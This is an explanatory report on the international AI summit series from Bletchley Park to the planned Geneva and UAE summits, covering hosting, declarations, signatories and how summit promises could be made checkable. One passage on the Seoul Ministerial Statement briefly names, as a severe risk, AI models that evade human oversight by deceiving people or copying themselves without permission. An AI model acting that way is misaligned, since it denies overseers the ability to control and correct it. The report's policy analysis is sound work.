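# The international AI summits after Paris: who hosts them, and how their results can be made concrete

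## What are the AI summits, and what happened from Bletchley Park to Paris?

The AI summits are international meetings where heads of government and ministers discuss artificial intelligence with each other, the companies that build it, researchers, and civil society groups. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Summits in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (2026) followed. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

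No treaty created the AI summits, and they have no membership or secretariat. The closest thing to a founding clause is in the text from the first summit, where the governments present resolved to keep working on AI risks through existing international bodies and "future international AI Safety Summits", and said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. A government volunteers to host each summit, picks the date, theme and guests, and leads the drafting of any text the guests endorse at the end. The host can therefore change what the summits are about, as France did for the third one.

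### Bletchley Park, November 2023

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea of a British AI summit to a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 suggested that the UK convene a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. The deadline passed without one. Concern about more powerful systems grew after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Rishi Sunak's government set out to convene a summit on the narrower subject of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

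About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK had published five objectives for the summit in early September. Four concerned safety: a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for international collaboration, measures for individual organisations to take, and joint research on testing and standards. The fifth was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good.

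Governments agreed the main text on the first day. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas that worried them most. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies" at home, while accepting that national approaches may differ. The word "respective" means that no government promised to do the same thing as any other. The text contains no targets, and no dates apart from the hope of meeting again in 2024.

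Twenty-eight countries and the European Union are on the Bletchley Declaration's official list, and New Zealand added its name in October 2024. (Ritchie and colleagues put attendance at 27 countries.) China's signature got the most attention. The UK Government (2023) announced an agreement among leading AI nations "including the United States and China", and Ritchie and colleagues describe it as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both countries signed. The two countries did not sign a common text at Seoul or Paris.

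The second day was more practical. Some of the countries agreed with the companies developing frontier AI on a plan for government-led testing of new models before release, though each country committed only "depending on their circumstances". All the countries present welcomed a "State of the Science" report, which the UK commissioned from a group under Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. The UK also presented its new AI Safety Institute, the first of several government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced £80 million for responsible AI work in Africa.

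The chair's summary also lists eight bolder policies that participants raised and agreed to revisit at the next summits, in South Korea and France. One was to put voluntary company commitments on a legal footing. Another was to presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, perhaps once the model passes a certain level of capability. A third was to let governments test models early in training, not just around deployment. In Seoul, ministers returned to the idea of capability levels in a softer form. The Paris statement contains nothing on any of these three policies.

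### Seoul, May 2024

The UK and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, only six months after the first. According to the consultancy DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), the UK had concluded that an annual meeting was too slow for the technology, so it worked with South Korea on a "mini-Summit". China Daily reported that President Yoon Suk-yeol and Sunak chaired a video meeting of leaders on the first day, and that ministers met in person on the second.

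The AI Seoul Summit had already dropped "safety" from its title. The hosts' joint announcement, the UK Government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, still put safety first, but added talks on innovation and on sharing the benefits of AI. By the time the leaders met, safety, innovation and inclusivity had become "interrelated goals" of equal rank.

Governments adopted three texts in Seoul, all reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders agreed two of them, the Seoul Declaration and an annexed Statement of Intent on cooperation in AI safety science. Only the EU and ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore) joined these two. In the annex, they stated a "shared ambition" to build an international network for AI safety science and listed possible forms of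 cooperation, such as sharing information about models and creating tests jointly.

On the second day a larger group, 27 countries and the EU, endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. People who describe Seoul as an 11-signature summit are counting only the leaders' text. Brazil, China and Ireland were on the Bletchley list but not the ministerial one, which added Mexico and New Zealand. The UK Government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, records that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and took part in discussions, including the ministers' discussion of safety. But China did not endorse any of the three texts, which DGA Group describes as a decision to decline.

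The ministerial statement is the most specific text on danger that the first three summits produced. Ministers wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They said they planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, which are defined levels of capability or risk that trigger an agreed response, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France. The UK's press release described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", a firmer commitment than the ministers signed.

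On the first day in Seoul, sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Chinese industry was therefore represented among the signatories, although the Chinese government was not. The companies' promise had the clearest deadline of any made at the summit, since each leading developer without a published safety framework was to publish one before Paris. A safety framework is a policy on which risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. A later section covers how many developers met the deadline.

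### Paris, February 2025

France held the third summit, the AI Action Summit, at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) gives the summit's aim as establishing "scientific foundations, solutions and standards for more sustainable AI". The three objectives were wide access to independent and reliable AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and effective and inclusive global governance. Discussion covered five themes: AI for public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance.

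The Paris summit was also far bigger than Bletchley Park, which had 29 governments, counting the EU, and about 150 people in the room. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Over 800 people had taken part in preparatory groups since the previous summer, and around 100 side events took place in the days before and after. CSIS analyst Laura Caroli thought the size made consensus harder but served France's goal of attracting investment.

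The main text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, lists six priorities, from narrowing digital divides to avoiding market concentration. It also lists three pieces of work: a platform and incubator for public interest AI, a discussion of AI's energy use with a new observatory at the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs. One short paragraph covers safety. In it, the signatories commend the two earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The statement does not mention frontier AI, catastrophic harm or model testing, and it contains none of the threshold proposals that ministers in Seoul had hoped to bring.

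Counts of the signatories range from 57 to 61, mostly because the published lists differ and include organisations as well as countries. An early list, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces, has 73 entries. It names Estonia twice and includes UN bodies, NGOs, research institutes and an AI company, Hugging Face. Without the duplicate and the organisations, 57 countries remain. The list on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) omits most of the organisations and adds Cambodia, giving 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs, one more than appear on that list.

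| Text | Countries | Other bodies | China | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | EU | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, 2024 | 10 | EU | no | yes | yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | EU | no | yes | yes |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | EU, African Union Commission | yes | no | no |

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, and their reasons had little in common.

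Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* noted that Washington gave no official reason for not signing the Paris statement. Vice President JD Vance did give a speech at the summit. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity", he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), and not about safety, the subject that had given the first summit its name. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and attacked the EU's rules on online content and data protection by name. Because the Paris statement is not about EU regulation, the speech is better evidence of the American mood than of any objection to the text, though some of the press took it as the explanation.

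The American objections to the text are known only from second-hand reports. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked its multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. According to DGA Group, the delegation also wanted language critical of China and did not get it. The Times reported that the US had set three conditions: no mention of existential risk (the possibility that AI destroys humanity), of AI's environmental impact, or of the United Nations. If that is right, the drafters met only the first. The final text leaves out existential risk, but it has sustainability in its title and cites the UN repeatedly.

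The UK government briefly explained why it had not signed the declaration. "This isn't about the US", a Downing Street spokesman said in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. The government objected that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated both objections in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, adding that the UK had agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

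The second point, on security, is more convincing. The Seoul texts that the UK had co-sponsored were hardly clearer on global governance than the Paris statement. But ministers in Seoul had written about chemical and biological weapons and about models that escape oversight, and the Paris statement mentions neither. The UK may also have wanted to stay close to Washington. The spokesman denied this, and no document from the time confirms it or rules it out.

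### Did Paris open up a club or abandon its purpose?

People who had worked on AI safety since Bletchley Park reacted badly to the Paris summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, described the original aims as strengthening the science of frontier risk, giving companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and building cooperation across geopolitical divides. In Paris, he wrote, discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Groups presented their safety work in hotels around the city, and the discussion of Bengio's report took place in a back room. DGA Group give a similar account, adding that safety was an official track and the organisers removed its panels from the main programme at the last minute. A British official complained to the firm that, of 1,000 people invited,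 950 were irrelevant to the challenges of frontier models.

The opposite view is that Bletchley Park was too small and focused too much on one kind of danger. Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit*, a blog post from a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, praised France for "widening the aperture" to workers, open research and sustainability, and called the 60 government signatures, including China's, a positive signal. This is an insider's view, since its author sat on the summit's steering committee and the organisation is on the early list of signatories. Three outsiders, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, partly agreed, and in *The Paris AI Summit* welcomed the move away from a rhetoric of existential threats.

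Comparing the country lists gives a rough measure of how much participation widened. Of the 58 countries on the Canadian list, 36 had not been at Bletchley Park, but 21 of those are EU member states, which the EU had in a sense already represented there, and Mexico and New Zealand had joined in Seoul. The other 13 were newcomers, among them South Africa, Senegal, Morocco, Thailand, Cambodia and Uruguay. The African Union Commission was also new. Besides the US and the UK, four countries from the Bletchley list are missing: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several other Bletchley countries "refused to sign", which may be true of these four, though an absent name could also mean slow paperwork. Attendance widened more than the list of signatories did, and the preparatory groups clearly included people whom a 150-seat summit would have kept out.

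The new agenda may also have done little for the people it was meant to serve. Euronews (2025) quoted an expert who wanted more on fair trade between large technology companies and smaller countries, and on access to computing power. The title of the Oxford paper calls Paris a "missed opportunity". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the same phrase for different reasons. He wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies in the lead, the risks of AI, and the economic upheaval he expects. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits because of the lack of tangible results.

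The Paris summit did drop the safety work from its official programme and statement, but the work continued alongside the summit. The full version of Bengio's report came out shortly before it, many companies had published their frameworks, and China used the week to present its own network of AI safety bodies. However, governments no longer sat down with that material and had to respond to it. This is a serious loss, because only a summit could provide that occasion.

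France had chosen its theme half a year before the American election, however, so the political realignment to which Ó hÉigeartaigh largely attributes the turn explains at most part of the change of agenda. The leaders' declaration from Seoul, in May 2024, already looks forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France", and both President Biden's government and Sunak's endorsed it. The last-minute removal of panels would fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's account better, since it includes the need to adapt to "post-election political realities" after Donald Trump's return.

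### The kinds of thing a summit produces

The summits produce five kinds of output, which differ in who has to act afterwards. Most reports on them concentrate on one kind, the declaration.

A declaration is a text that governments endorse without being legally bound by it. Officials usually finish the text before their leaders arrive. For Paris, the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that EU member states approved the statement as a non-binding instrument on the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Because declarations are not legally enforceable, the strength of a commitment depends largely on its verb. Governments that "resolve" to do something commit themselves to more than those that "recognise" a need for it or only "note" someone else's promise, as the Seoul leaders did with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

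Those commitments are a company pledge, meaning that firms make the promise and governments provide the venue. Paris also had one, the Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work, in which companies promised to train workers and protect their privacy. A pledge can be more exact than a declaration because a few companies can agree on wording that dozens of governments never would, but it leaves open who, if anyone, will check that the companies keep it.

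A summit can commission a report, which gives experts a task and a deadline. The only example from these years is Bengio's report, which has had three names: the "State of the Science" report at Bletchley Park, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI for the interim edition of May 2024, and the International AI Safety Report since January 2025. The trade association techUK reports in *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* that 96 experts worked on the first full edition, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. The experts describe what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and which techniques might reduce them, but they make no policy recommendations and leave the decisions to governments.

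New bodies range from government institutes with their own staff, like the UK's, to loose alliances. The Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, which France and two UN agencies launched in Paris, started with 91 members, including 37 technology companies and ten countries. The network of job observatories planned in the Paris statement is looser still and has no named lead.

The last kind is a fund. The largest from the first three summits is Current AI, a foundation for public interest AI. According to techUK, the French government, philanthropies and companies including Google and Salesforce put in an initial $400 million. DGA Group gives the sum in euros, with a target of €2.5 billion over five years. At the same summit, in Paris, leaders also announced much larger, separate investment plans for France and the EU. President Macron presented €109 billion of investment in French AI,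 including up to €50 billion from Abu Dhabi, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, presented €200 billion for Europe, three quarters of it a private pledge. The other governments in Paris had no part in these plans and no way to follow them up.

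## Who decides which country hosts next?

Governments choose AI summit hosts informally, without a set rule, formal bids or a vote. In practice, a government offers to host, the government running the current summit agrees, and they announce it there. The series now has hosts up to 2028, and every host from New Delhi onwards was chosen this way.

The first handover worked differently because the UK named two successors at once. The British technology minister, Michelle Donelan, opened the Bletchley Park summit on 1 November 2023 by announcing that South Korea would host in six months and France in a year, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023). In January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, Velasco noted in *The AI Summit Series*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, that there were no public plans for anything after Paris.

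### From India's offer to the Emirates' announcement

On the last day of the Paris summit, 11 February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India would "be happy to host the next AI summit". President Macron's office confirmed the same day that India would host, as reported in Business Recorder's *India to host next AI summit* (2025). Modi was co-chairing the Paris summit, so the French probably expected the offer. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's electronics and IT ministry, told Odisha Bytes that the summit would take place "later this year", but it was not held in 2025. By October of that year India was advertising 19 and 20 February 2026, the dates given in the Embassy of India in São Tomé's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2025).

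Switzerland's route to hosting is the best documented. At the Paris summit, Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, expressed interest in hosting. On 25 June 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, declared that it intended to hold a summit in Geneva in 2027. It told two departments to start preparing and to work with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). On 28 January 2026 the government announced that it had the money. But it left the "final decision" to the New Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi on 19 February that Switzerland would host.

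The Federal Council did not explain who would take that final decision, or how. It was probably a formality, because "all parties involved" had already reaffirmed their commitment in January and Japan, a potential rival, had accepted the Swiss claim before the New Delhi summit opened. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, a set of planning slides from early 2026, lists Switzerland as the next host after India because it had said it would host. Declaring early and having the current host's cooperation seem to have been enough.

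The United Arab Emirates secured 2028 at the same summit. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* reports that Parmelin called the country the 2028 host in his own announcement, and the Emirati state news agency confirmed it in Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). It is less clear how the Emirates got the slot. In May 2026, Swiss officials told an online workshop that the Emirates and Japan had both "expressed interest" in hosting future summits, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). That is weaker than what the Emirates had claimed three months earlier. It may just be loose wording, but there is no official record of hosts to check it against.

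The Swiss and Emirati governments also described the Emirates' role in the 2027 Geneva summit differently. The Emirati news agency reported that the Emirates would co-chair it. Parmelin called the country a partner, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi meets President of Swiss Confederation* mentions only a Swiss "interest in partnering". The Swiss Federal Council's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026) reports that Parmelin met the crown prince but does not mention a co-chair.

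### How much notice each host had

The table counts from the first firm public announcement of the host to the opening day.

| Summit | Host announced | Opening day | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | 1 November 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 6½ months |
| Paris | 1 November 2023 | 10 February 2025 | 15 months |
| New Delhi | 11 February 2025 | 16 February 2026 | 12 months |
| Geneva | 19 February 2026 | 21 June 2027 | 16 months |
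| United Arab Emirates | 19 February 2026 | 2028, no date yet | 22 to 34 months |

The Geneva figure understates the time Switzerland has. Counted from its statement of intent in June 2025, that time is 24 months, twice as long as India's.

South Korea had the least time to prepare, but six months was enough for the smaller event it planned. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023) already called it a "mini virtual summit" a week after Bletchley Park.

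France and India both missed the dates they first had in mind. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* gave autumn 2024 as the expected date of the French summit, but by September of that year UKTN's *UK to host AI Safety Summit follow-up in San Francisco* (2024) gave February 2025. In Seoul, ministers and companies had made the French summit the deadline for their proposals and safety frameworks, when the UK Government could say only that it would take place in "the next 12 months". Any delay to the summit therefore also delayed their deadline.

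Switzerland has used its extra time to settle things early:

- By 23 June 2026 it had a name, the "Geneva AI Summit", which officials gave to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026).
- On 6 July Rösti announced the exact dates, almost a year ahead, as reported in La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).
- On 12 August the government set the theme and a budget of nearly six million francs. It also put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its aims, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

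Settling the budget, for example, takes time. In June 2025 the Federal Council assumed that the summit would cost the state nothing extra, and gave its departments until early 2026 to work out the details. A host with twelve months' notice would have had to work out the budget while already booking the venue.

Japan's Cabinet Office has drawn up a list of what a host has to arrange. The list is for a summit at least two years away. It includes the costs of security, transport and accommodation, a city with suitable facilities, rules on whom to invite and at what rank, and a date that avoids both other international meetings and the domestic political calendar. The agenda alone involves five ministries and agencies.

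Guests also need advance notice. At the May 2026 workshop, civil society groups told the Swiss that visa refusals and travel costs keep out the organisations with the most relevant experience, particularly those from poorer countries. The Swiss could still act on this because the summit's format, scope and date were undecided. A host with a year or less to prepare is more likely to invite people who can easily attend.

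But more notice has not so far led to more continuity. South Korea had the shortest notice of any host, and its summit carried forward the safety work begun at Bletchley. France had over twice as long to prepare and turned away from that work. The most likely explanation is that the UK co-hosted the Seoul summit, so officials who had drafted the Bletchley Declaration were still involved. This compares only two summits, but it suggests that who helps the host matters more than how much notice the host gets.

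### Is the informal method a good one?

The best argument for letting countries volunteer to host is that a volunteer wants the job. Switzerland offered its own money and staff and had its president make the announcement, so its government has a strong reason not to let the summit fail.

The method is also fast, and no other government has a veto. That mattered in February 2025, just after governments split over the Paris statement. If they had needed to agree on a selection procedure that week, there might well have been no fourth summit. India needed only France's consent. Speed is a weaker argument now, since the series has hosts for the next two years and there is time for a slower procedure to choose the host after that.

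The main argument against the informal method is that each host starts over. Before the Paris summit, Velasco argued that the widening agenda made the summits overlap with other international meetings and made it harder for hosts, especially those with fewer resources, to build on each other's work. Velasco also expected promises on different subjects to pile up until they became difficult to track.

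This is a complaint about how hosts set agendas, and a formal rota would not fix it if every host could still pick its own theme. But relying on volunteers probably makes it worse, because governments volunteer for reasons of their own. The Federal Council wanted to reinforce Switzerland's position as a "strong and dynamic research and innovation hub". The Emirati announcement describes the country as a "global hub for advanced technology". Japan's Cabinet Office hopes to attract foreign companies, talent and investment, and to spread the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of international guidelines for AI developers that Japan launched when it chaired the G7 in 2023. These are normal reasons to host a summit, but they don't give a host any reason to spend two days checking what happened to an earlier host's declaration.

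No host is required to do that checking, and it has happened only when a government chose to do it. CSIS described the Seoul summit as intended to monitor progress on the Bletchley principles. In November 2024 the UK, though no longer a summit host, organised a conference in San Francisco on putting the Seoul commitments into practice. Participants from Asia at the May 2026 workshop asked whether Geneva would track the promises made at earlier summits. Swiss officials said that they want continuity and are considering how to institutionalise the series. A later section covers proposals for doing so, including bidding and rotation.

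On balance, choosing hosts informally was the right way to keep the summits going in 2025, but it works poorly for getting anything finished.

### After 2028

In early 2025 it was uncertain whether there would be another summit. That uncertainty has ended, at least until 2028, but it is still unclear who will host in 2029 and who will choose the host.

Japan appears to be the only country that has publicly asked to host a later summit. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi first told ministries on 19 December 2025 to work towards hosting one "as early as possible", according to *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*, a report by Jiji Press. Her officials aimed for 2028 or later. Their next step was to find out at the New Delhi summit which other countries wanted to host, since they had heard that some were considering it. Even a G7 government with a serious bid had to ask other countries to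 learn who its competitors were. By the end of that summit, the United Arab Emirates had secured the 2028 summit.

Since then Japan has repeated its offer often and has stopped attaching a year to it:

- On 17 June 2026 Takaichi raised it at the G7 summit in Evian, as recorded in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption* (2026).
- In early July a Japanese vice-minister told the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance that Japan would host "at the earliest opportunity". He also discussed AI and the hosting plan in a round of meetings with other governments, including the Emirates, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI’s attendance at the Global Dialogue* (2026).
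- On 10 July Takaichi told her AI minister, Onoda, to coordinate quickly with the countries concerned, in remarks published in Japan's Prime Minister's Office's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026).
- On 9 November she explained the aim again at an online meeting on AI security that France had called, as Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026).

Japan's record at the summits themselves is modest. According to its Cabinet Office, no one of ministerial rank attended any of the first three in person, though the then prime minister joined the leaders' session at Bletchley Park online. Because there are no criteria for choosing hosts, this record does not count against Japan.

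If the summits stay roughly annual, 2029 is the first free year. Japan could also try to host sooner, because no rule limits the series to one summit a year and the Seoul summit came only six months after Bletchley Park. Japan's phrase "the earliest opportunity" would fit either plan.

If past practice holds, the 2029 host will need the agreement of Switzerland or the Emirates, depending on when the host is announced. An announcement in Geneva in June 2027 would give Japan, or any other country that comes forward, at least 18 months to prepare. If the announcement is left until the Emirati summit, the next host could have about a year, as India did, or less.

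## What makes a summit promise checkable, and do checkable promises get kept?

The host of the 2029 AI summit will inherit promises from six earlier summits, but can follow up only those that somebody can check. Most of what governments wrote at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris cannot be checked. For example, the Bletchley signatories promised to build "respective risk-based policies" but never said what would count as breaking that promise, so even a researcher with access to every ministry's files could not tell whether they kept it.

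A checkable promise has an owner, an action, a date, a measure of success, and a checker who reports publicly whether the owner did it. Ideally, governments also agree in advance what happens if the owner fails. Without that agreement, an outsider can still judge the promise, but the owner has less reason to keep it.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Scholars of international law and politics compare agreements in a similar way. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed three dimensions:

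- **Obligation** is the degree to which a commitment legally binds the states that make it.
- **Precision** is how clearly the rules define what those states must, may or must not do.
- **Delegation** is how far states let third parties interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes, and perhaps make further rules.

Each is a matter of degree, and an agreement can be high on one and low on another. The paper codes a range of agreements as simply high or low, a method it describes as crude.

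| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | high | high | high |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | high | high | low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | high | low | low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security, 1975 | low | high | low |
| G7 | low | low | low |

The AI summit declarations belong in the bottom row with the G7. To make them checkable, governments would have to move them towards the Helsinki row and add a little delegation. Naming an owner, action, date and measure would make a promise more precise. Naming a checker would add only mild delegation, because monitoring and publicity rank far below binding regulations with central enforcement on the scale of delegated powers.

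A promise can be checkable without being legally binding. The Helsinki governments said explicitly that their text did not bind them in law, but they still wrote it fairly precisely. No host has tried to negotiate a treaty at an AI summit, and waiting for one would be a poor reason to keep promises vague.

Precision matters more in international agreements than in domestic law. Domestic lawmakers can use a loose standard like "due care" because courts will work out what it means. Few international agreements have a court to interpret them, so the interpreters are usually "the very actors whose conduct they are intended to govern", as Abbott and colleagues put it. For example, a government that promised to "strengthen cooperation" can decide for itself whether it has done so.

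Negotiators know this, and the authors attribute vagueness more to deliberate choice than to bad drafting. Negotiators often make a duty depend on circumstances. The UN climate convention, for example, lets each country consider its own priorities and circumstances before acting. The countries that agreed at Bletchley Park to test new AI models did the same, committing only "depending on their circumstances".

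A precise rule can still be weak. In the paper's example, drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less than usual. A "drive slowly" sign would slow them to 40, but a speed limit of 55 wouldn't slow them because they already drive below it.

### Rewriting one promise

Suppose sixty governments endorse this invented sentence at a summit: "We will strengthen the sharing of information on AI incidents, as appropriate." An official could rewrite it in six steps to make it checkable.

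1. **Owner.** "We" has to become somebody with a phone number. The official writes "the technology ministries of the twelve countries listed below", and deletes "as appropriate", which would let each ministry decide whether the promise applied to it.
2. **Action.** "Strengthen the sharing of information" becomes "send one another a report of the serious AI incidents in their country". An annex defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system contributed to a death or shut down an essential public service for more than a day.
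3. **Date.** The ministries will report on each quarter of 2028 within 30 days of its end.
4. **Measure.** If a ministry sends nothing, an outsider cannot tell a quiet quarter from a concealed accident. The official therefore adds that a ministry with no incidents must report that it had none. Twelve ministries reporting four times makes 48 reports, and the promise is met if all 48 arrive on time.
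5. **Checker.** A named university institute gets a copy of every report and publishes a table of who reported on time by 1 March 2029.
6. **After a miss.** A ministry that was late publishes its reasons and a new date within a month, and the next host puts the table on the agenda.

If 45 reports arrive on time, anyone can identify the three that did not and the ministries responsible, which was impossible with the original sentence.

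The new text has drawbacks. Forty-eight of the sixty governments have dropped out, and some of them may have the most to report. A ministry could also get a perfect score by hiding every accident and sending four blank reports. The institute could compare the reports with press coverage, but that would take money and judgement, and ministries would dispute the results.

Few promises from the AI summits would pass the first four steps. Ministers in Seoul gave their plan for risk thresholds a deadline and a rough action, but they put no ministry in charge and asked nobody to report back, so no government had to explain why the Paris statement contained no proposals. The AI companies' pledge in Seoul to publish safety frameworks came closer, since it had owners, an action and a date. The next section examines how well the companies kept it.

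### The record of the Nuclear Security Summits

The Nuclear Security Summits are the closest precedent for a summit series with checkable promises. President Barack Obama proposed them in 2009, and leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. They wanted to keep terrorists from getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the ingredients of a nuclear bomb. Like the AI summits, the series had volunteer hosts and relied on voluntary promises. But its subject was much narrower, and progress was easier to measure because officials can weigh uranium.

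The leaders of 47 countries endorsed a communiqué and a work plan at the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit. Cann, Davenport and Balza (2012), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, a report for two American non-profits, did not try to track whether countries carried out either one, because they found too many phrases like "as appropriate" and "as soon as possible" and no goals they could assess country by country.

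But 30 of the countries had also brought promises of their own, more than 60 in all, which became known as "house gifts". Ukraine, for example, promised to give up half of its highly enriched uranium by the end of 2010 and the rest by the 2012 summit. The American government agreed to help with money and equipment, at an expected cost of more than $60 million. Ukraine finished in March 2012, the month of the summit.

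About 60 percent of the 2010 house gifts were complete after a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Cann and colleagues estimated that about 80 percent were complete by February 2012, a month before leaders met again. They worked mainly from public documents, so they may have missed some progress that governments kept secret.

The 80 percent includes some promises that governments had fulfilled before the summit. Chile had shipped out its last 18 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in early 2010. The UK had ratified the UN treaty on nuclear terrorism in September 2009, seven months before the leaders met. The prospect of a summit may have led these governments, especially Chile's, to act sooner, but nobody can show that from the dates alone.

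Promises that depended on other people went less well. The Obama administration had promised to speed up ratification of two nuclear security treaties and sent Congress the necessary legislation in April 2011, but Congress had not passed it by the time of the 2012 report. Belarus promised to return all its highly enriched uranium to Russia before the Seoul summit, then broke that promise. The researchers did not count it among the summit pledges.

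From 2012, groups of countries also made joint promises called "gift baskets", 13 in Seoul and 14 in The Hague. These let willing governments go further than the consensus text. For example, five countries formed a working group on nuclear transport security and ran a joint exercise in 2013.

A later report with the same main title, *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2015), found that gift baskets with clear deliverables and arrangements for follow-up were more successful than those with vague commitments and unclear timetables. This is the most direct evidence that precision helps, but it is weaker than it sounds because the report did not score the gift baskets, and the governments that wrote clear ones may have been keener from the start.

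A clear target did not guarantee success either. One group of countries aimed to make medical isotopes in Europe without highly enriched uranium by 2015, but by March of that year the switch looked likely to take until at least 2017. The delay was easy to see because the group had set a date.

*The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) counts more than 935 commitments from 53 countries across the whole series, an average of 18 each. That figure mixes finished work with promises, though people sometimes treat it as a record of things done, and the Arms Control Association's press release for the report, *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits*, calls the commitments "actions". No comparable fulfilment rate exists for the later summits. Governments had rejected a common reporting form before the 2012 summit, so each chose what to include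 in its progress reports. *The Nuclear Security Summits* does not assess how far individual countries had carried out the gift baskets they joined.

### Why the next summit mattered

Participants in the nuclear summits knew they would soon meet again. Cann and colleagues described the next summit as a "forcing mechanism" that held governments to what they had promised at the last one. All 53 countries published at least one voluntary progress report, and nearly all published one for every summit they attended.

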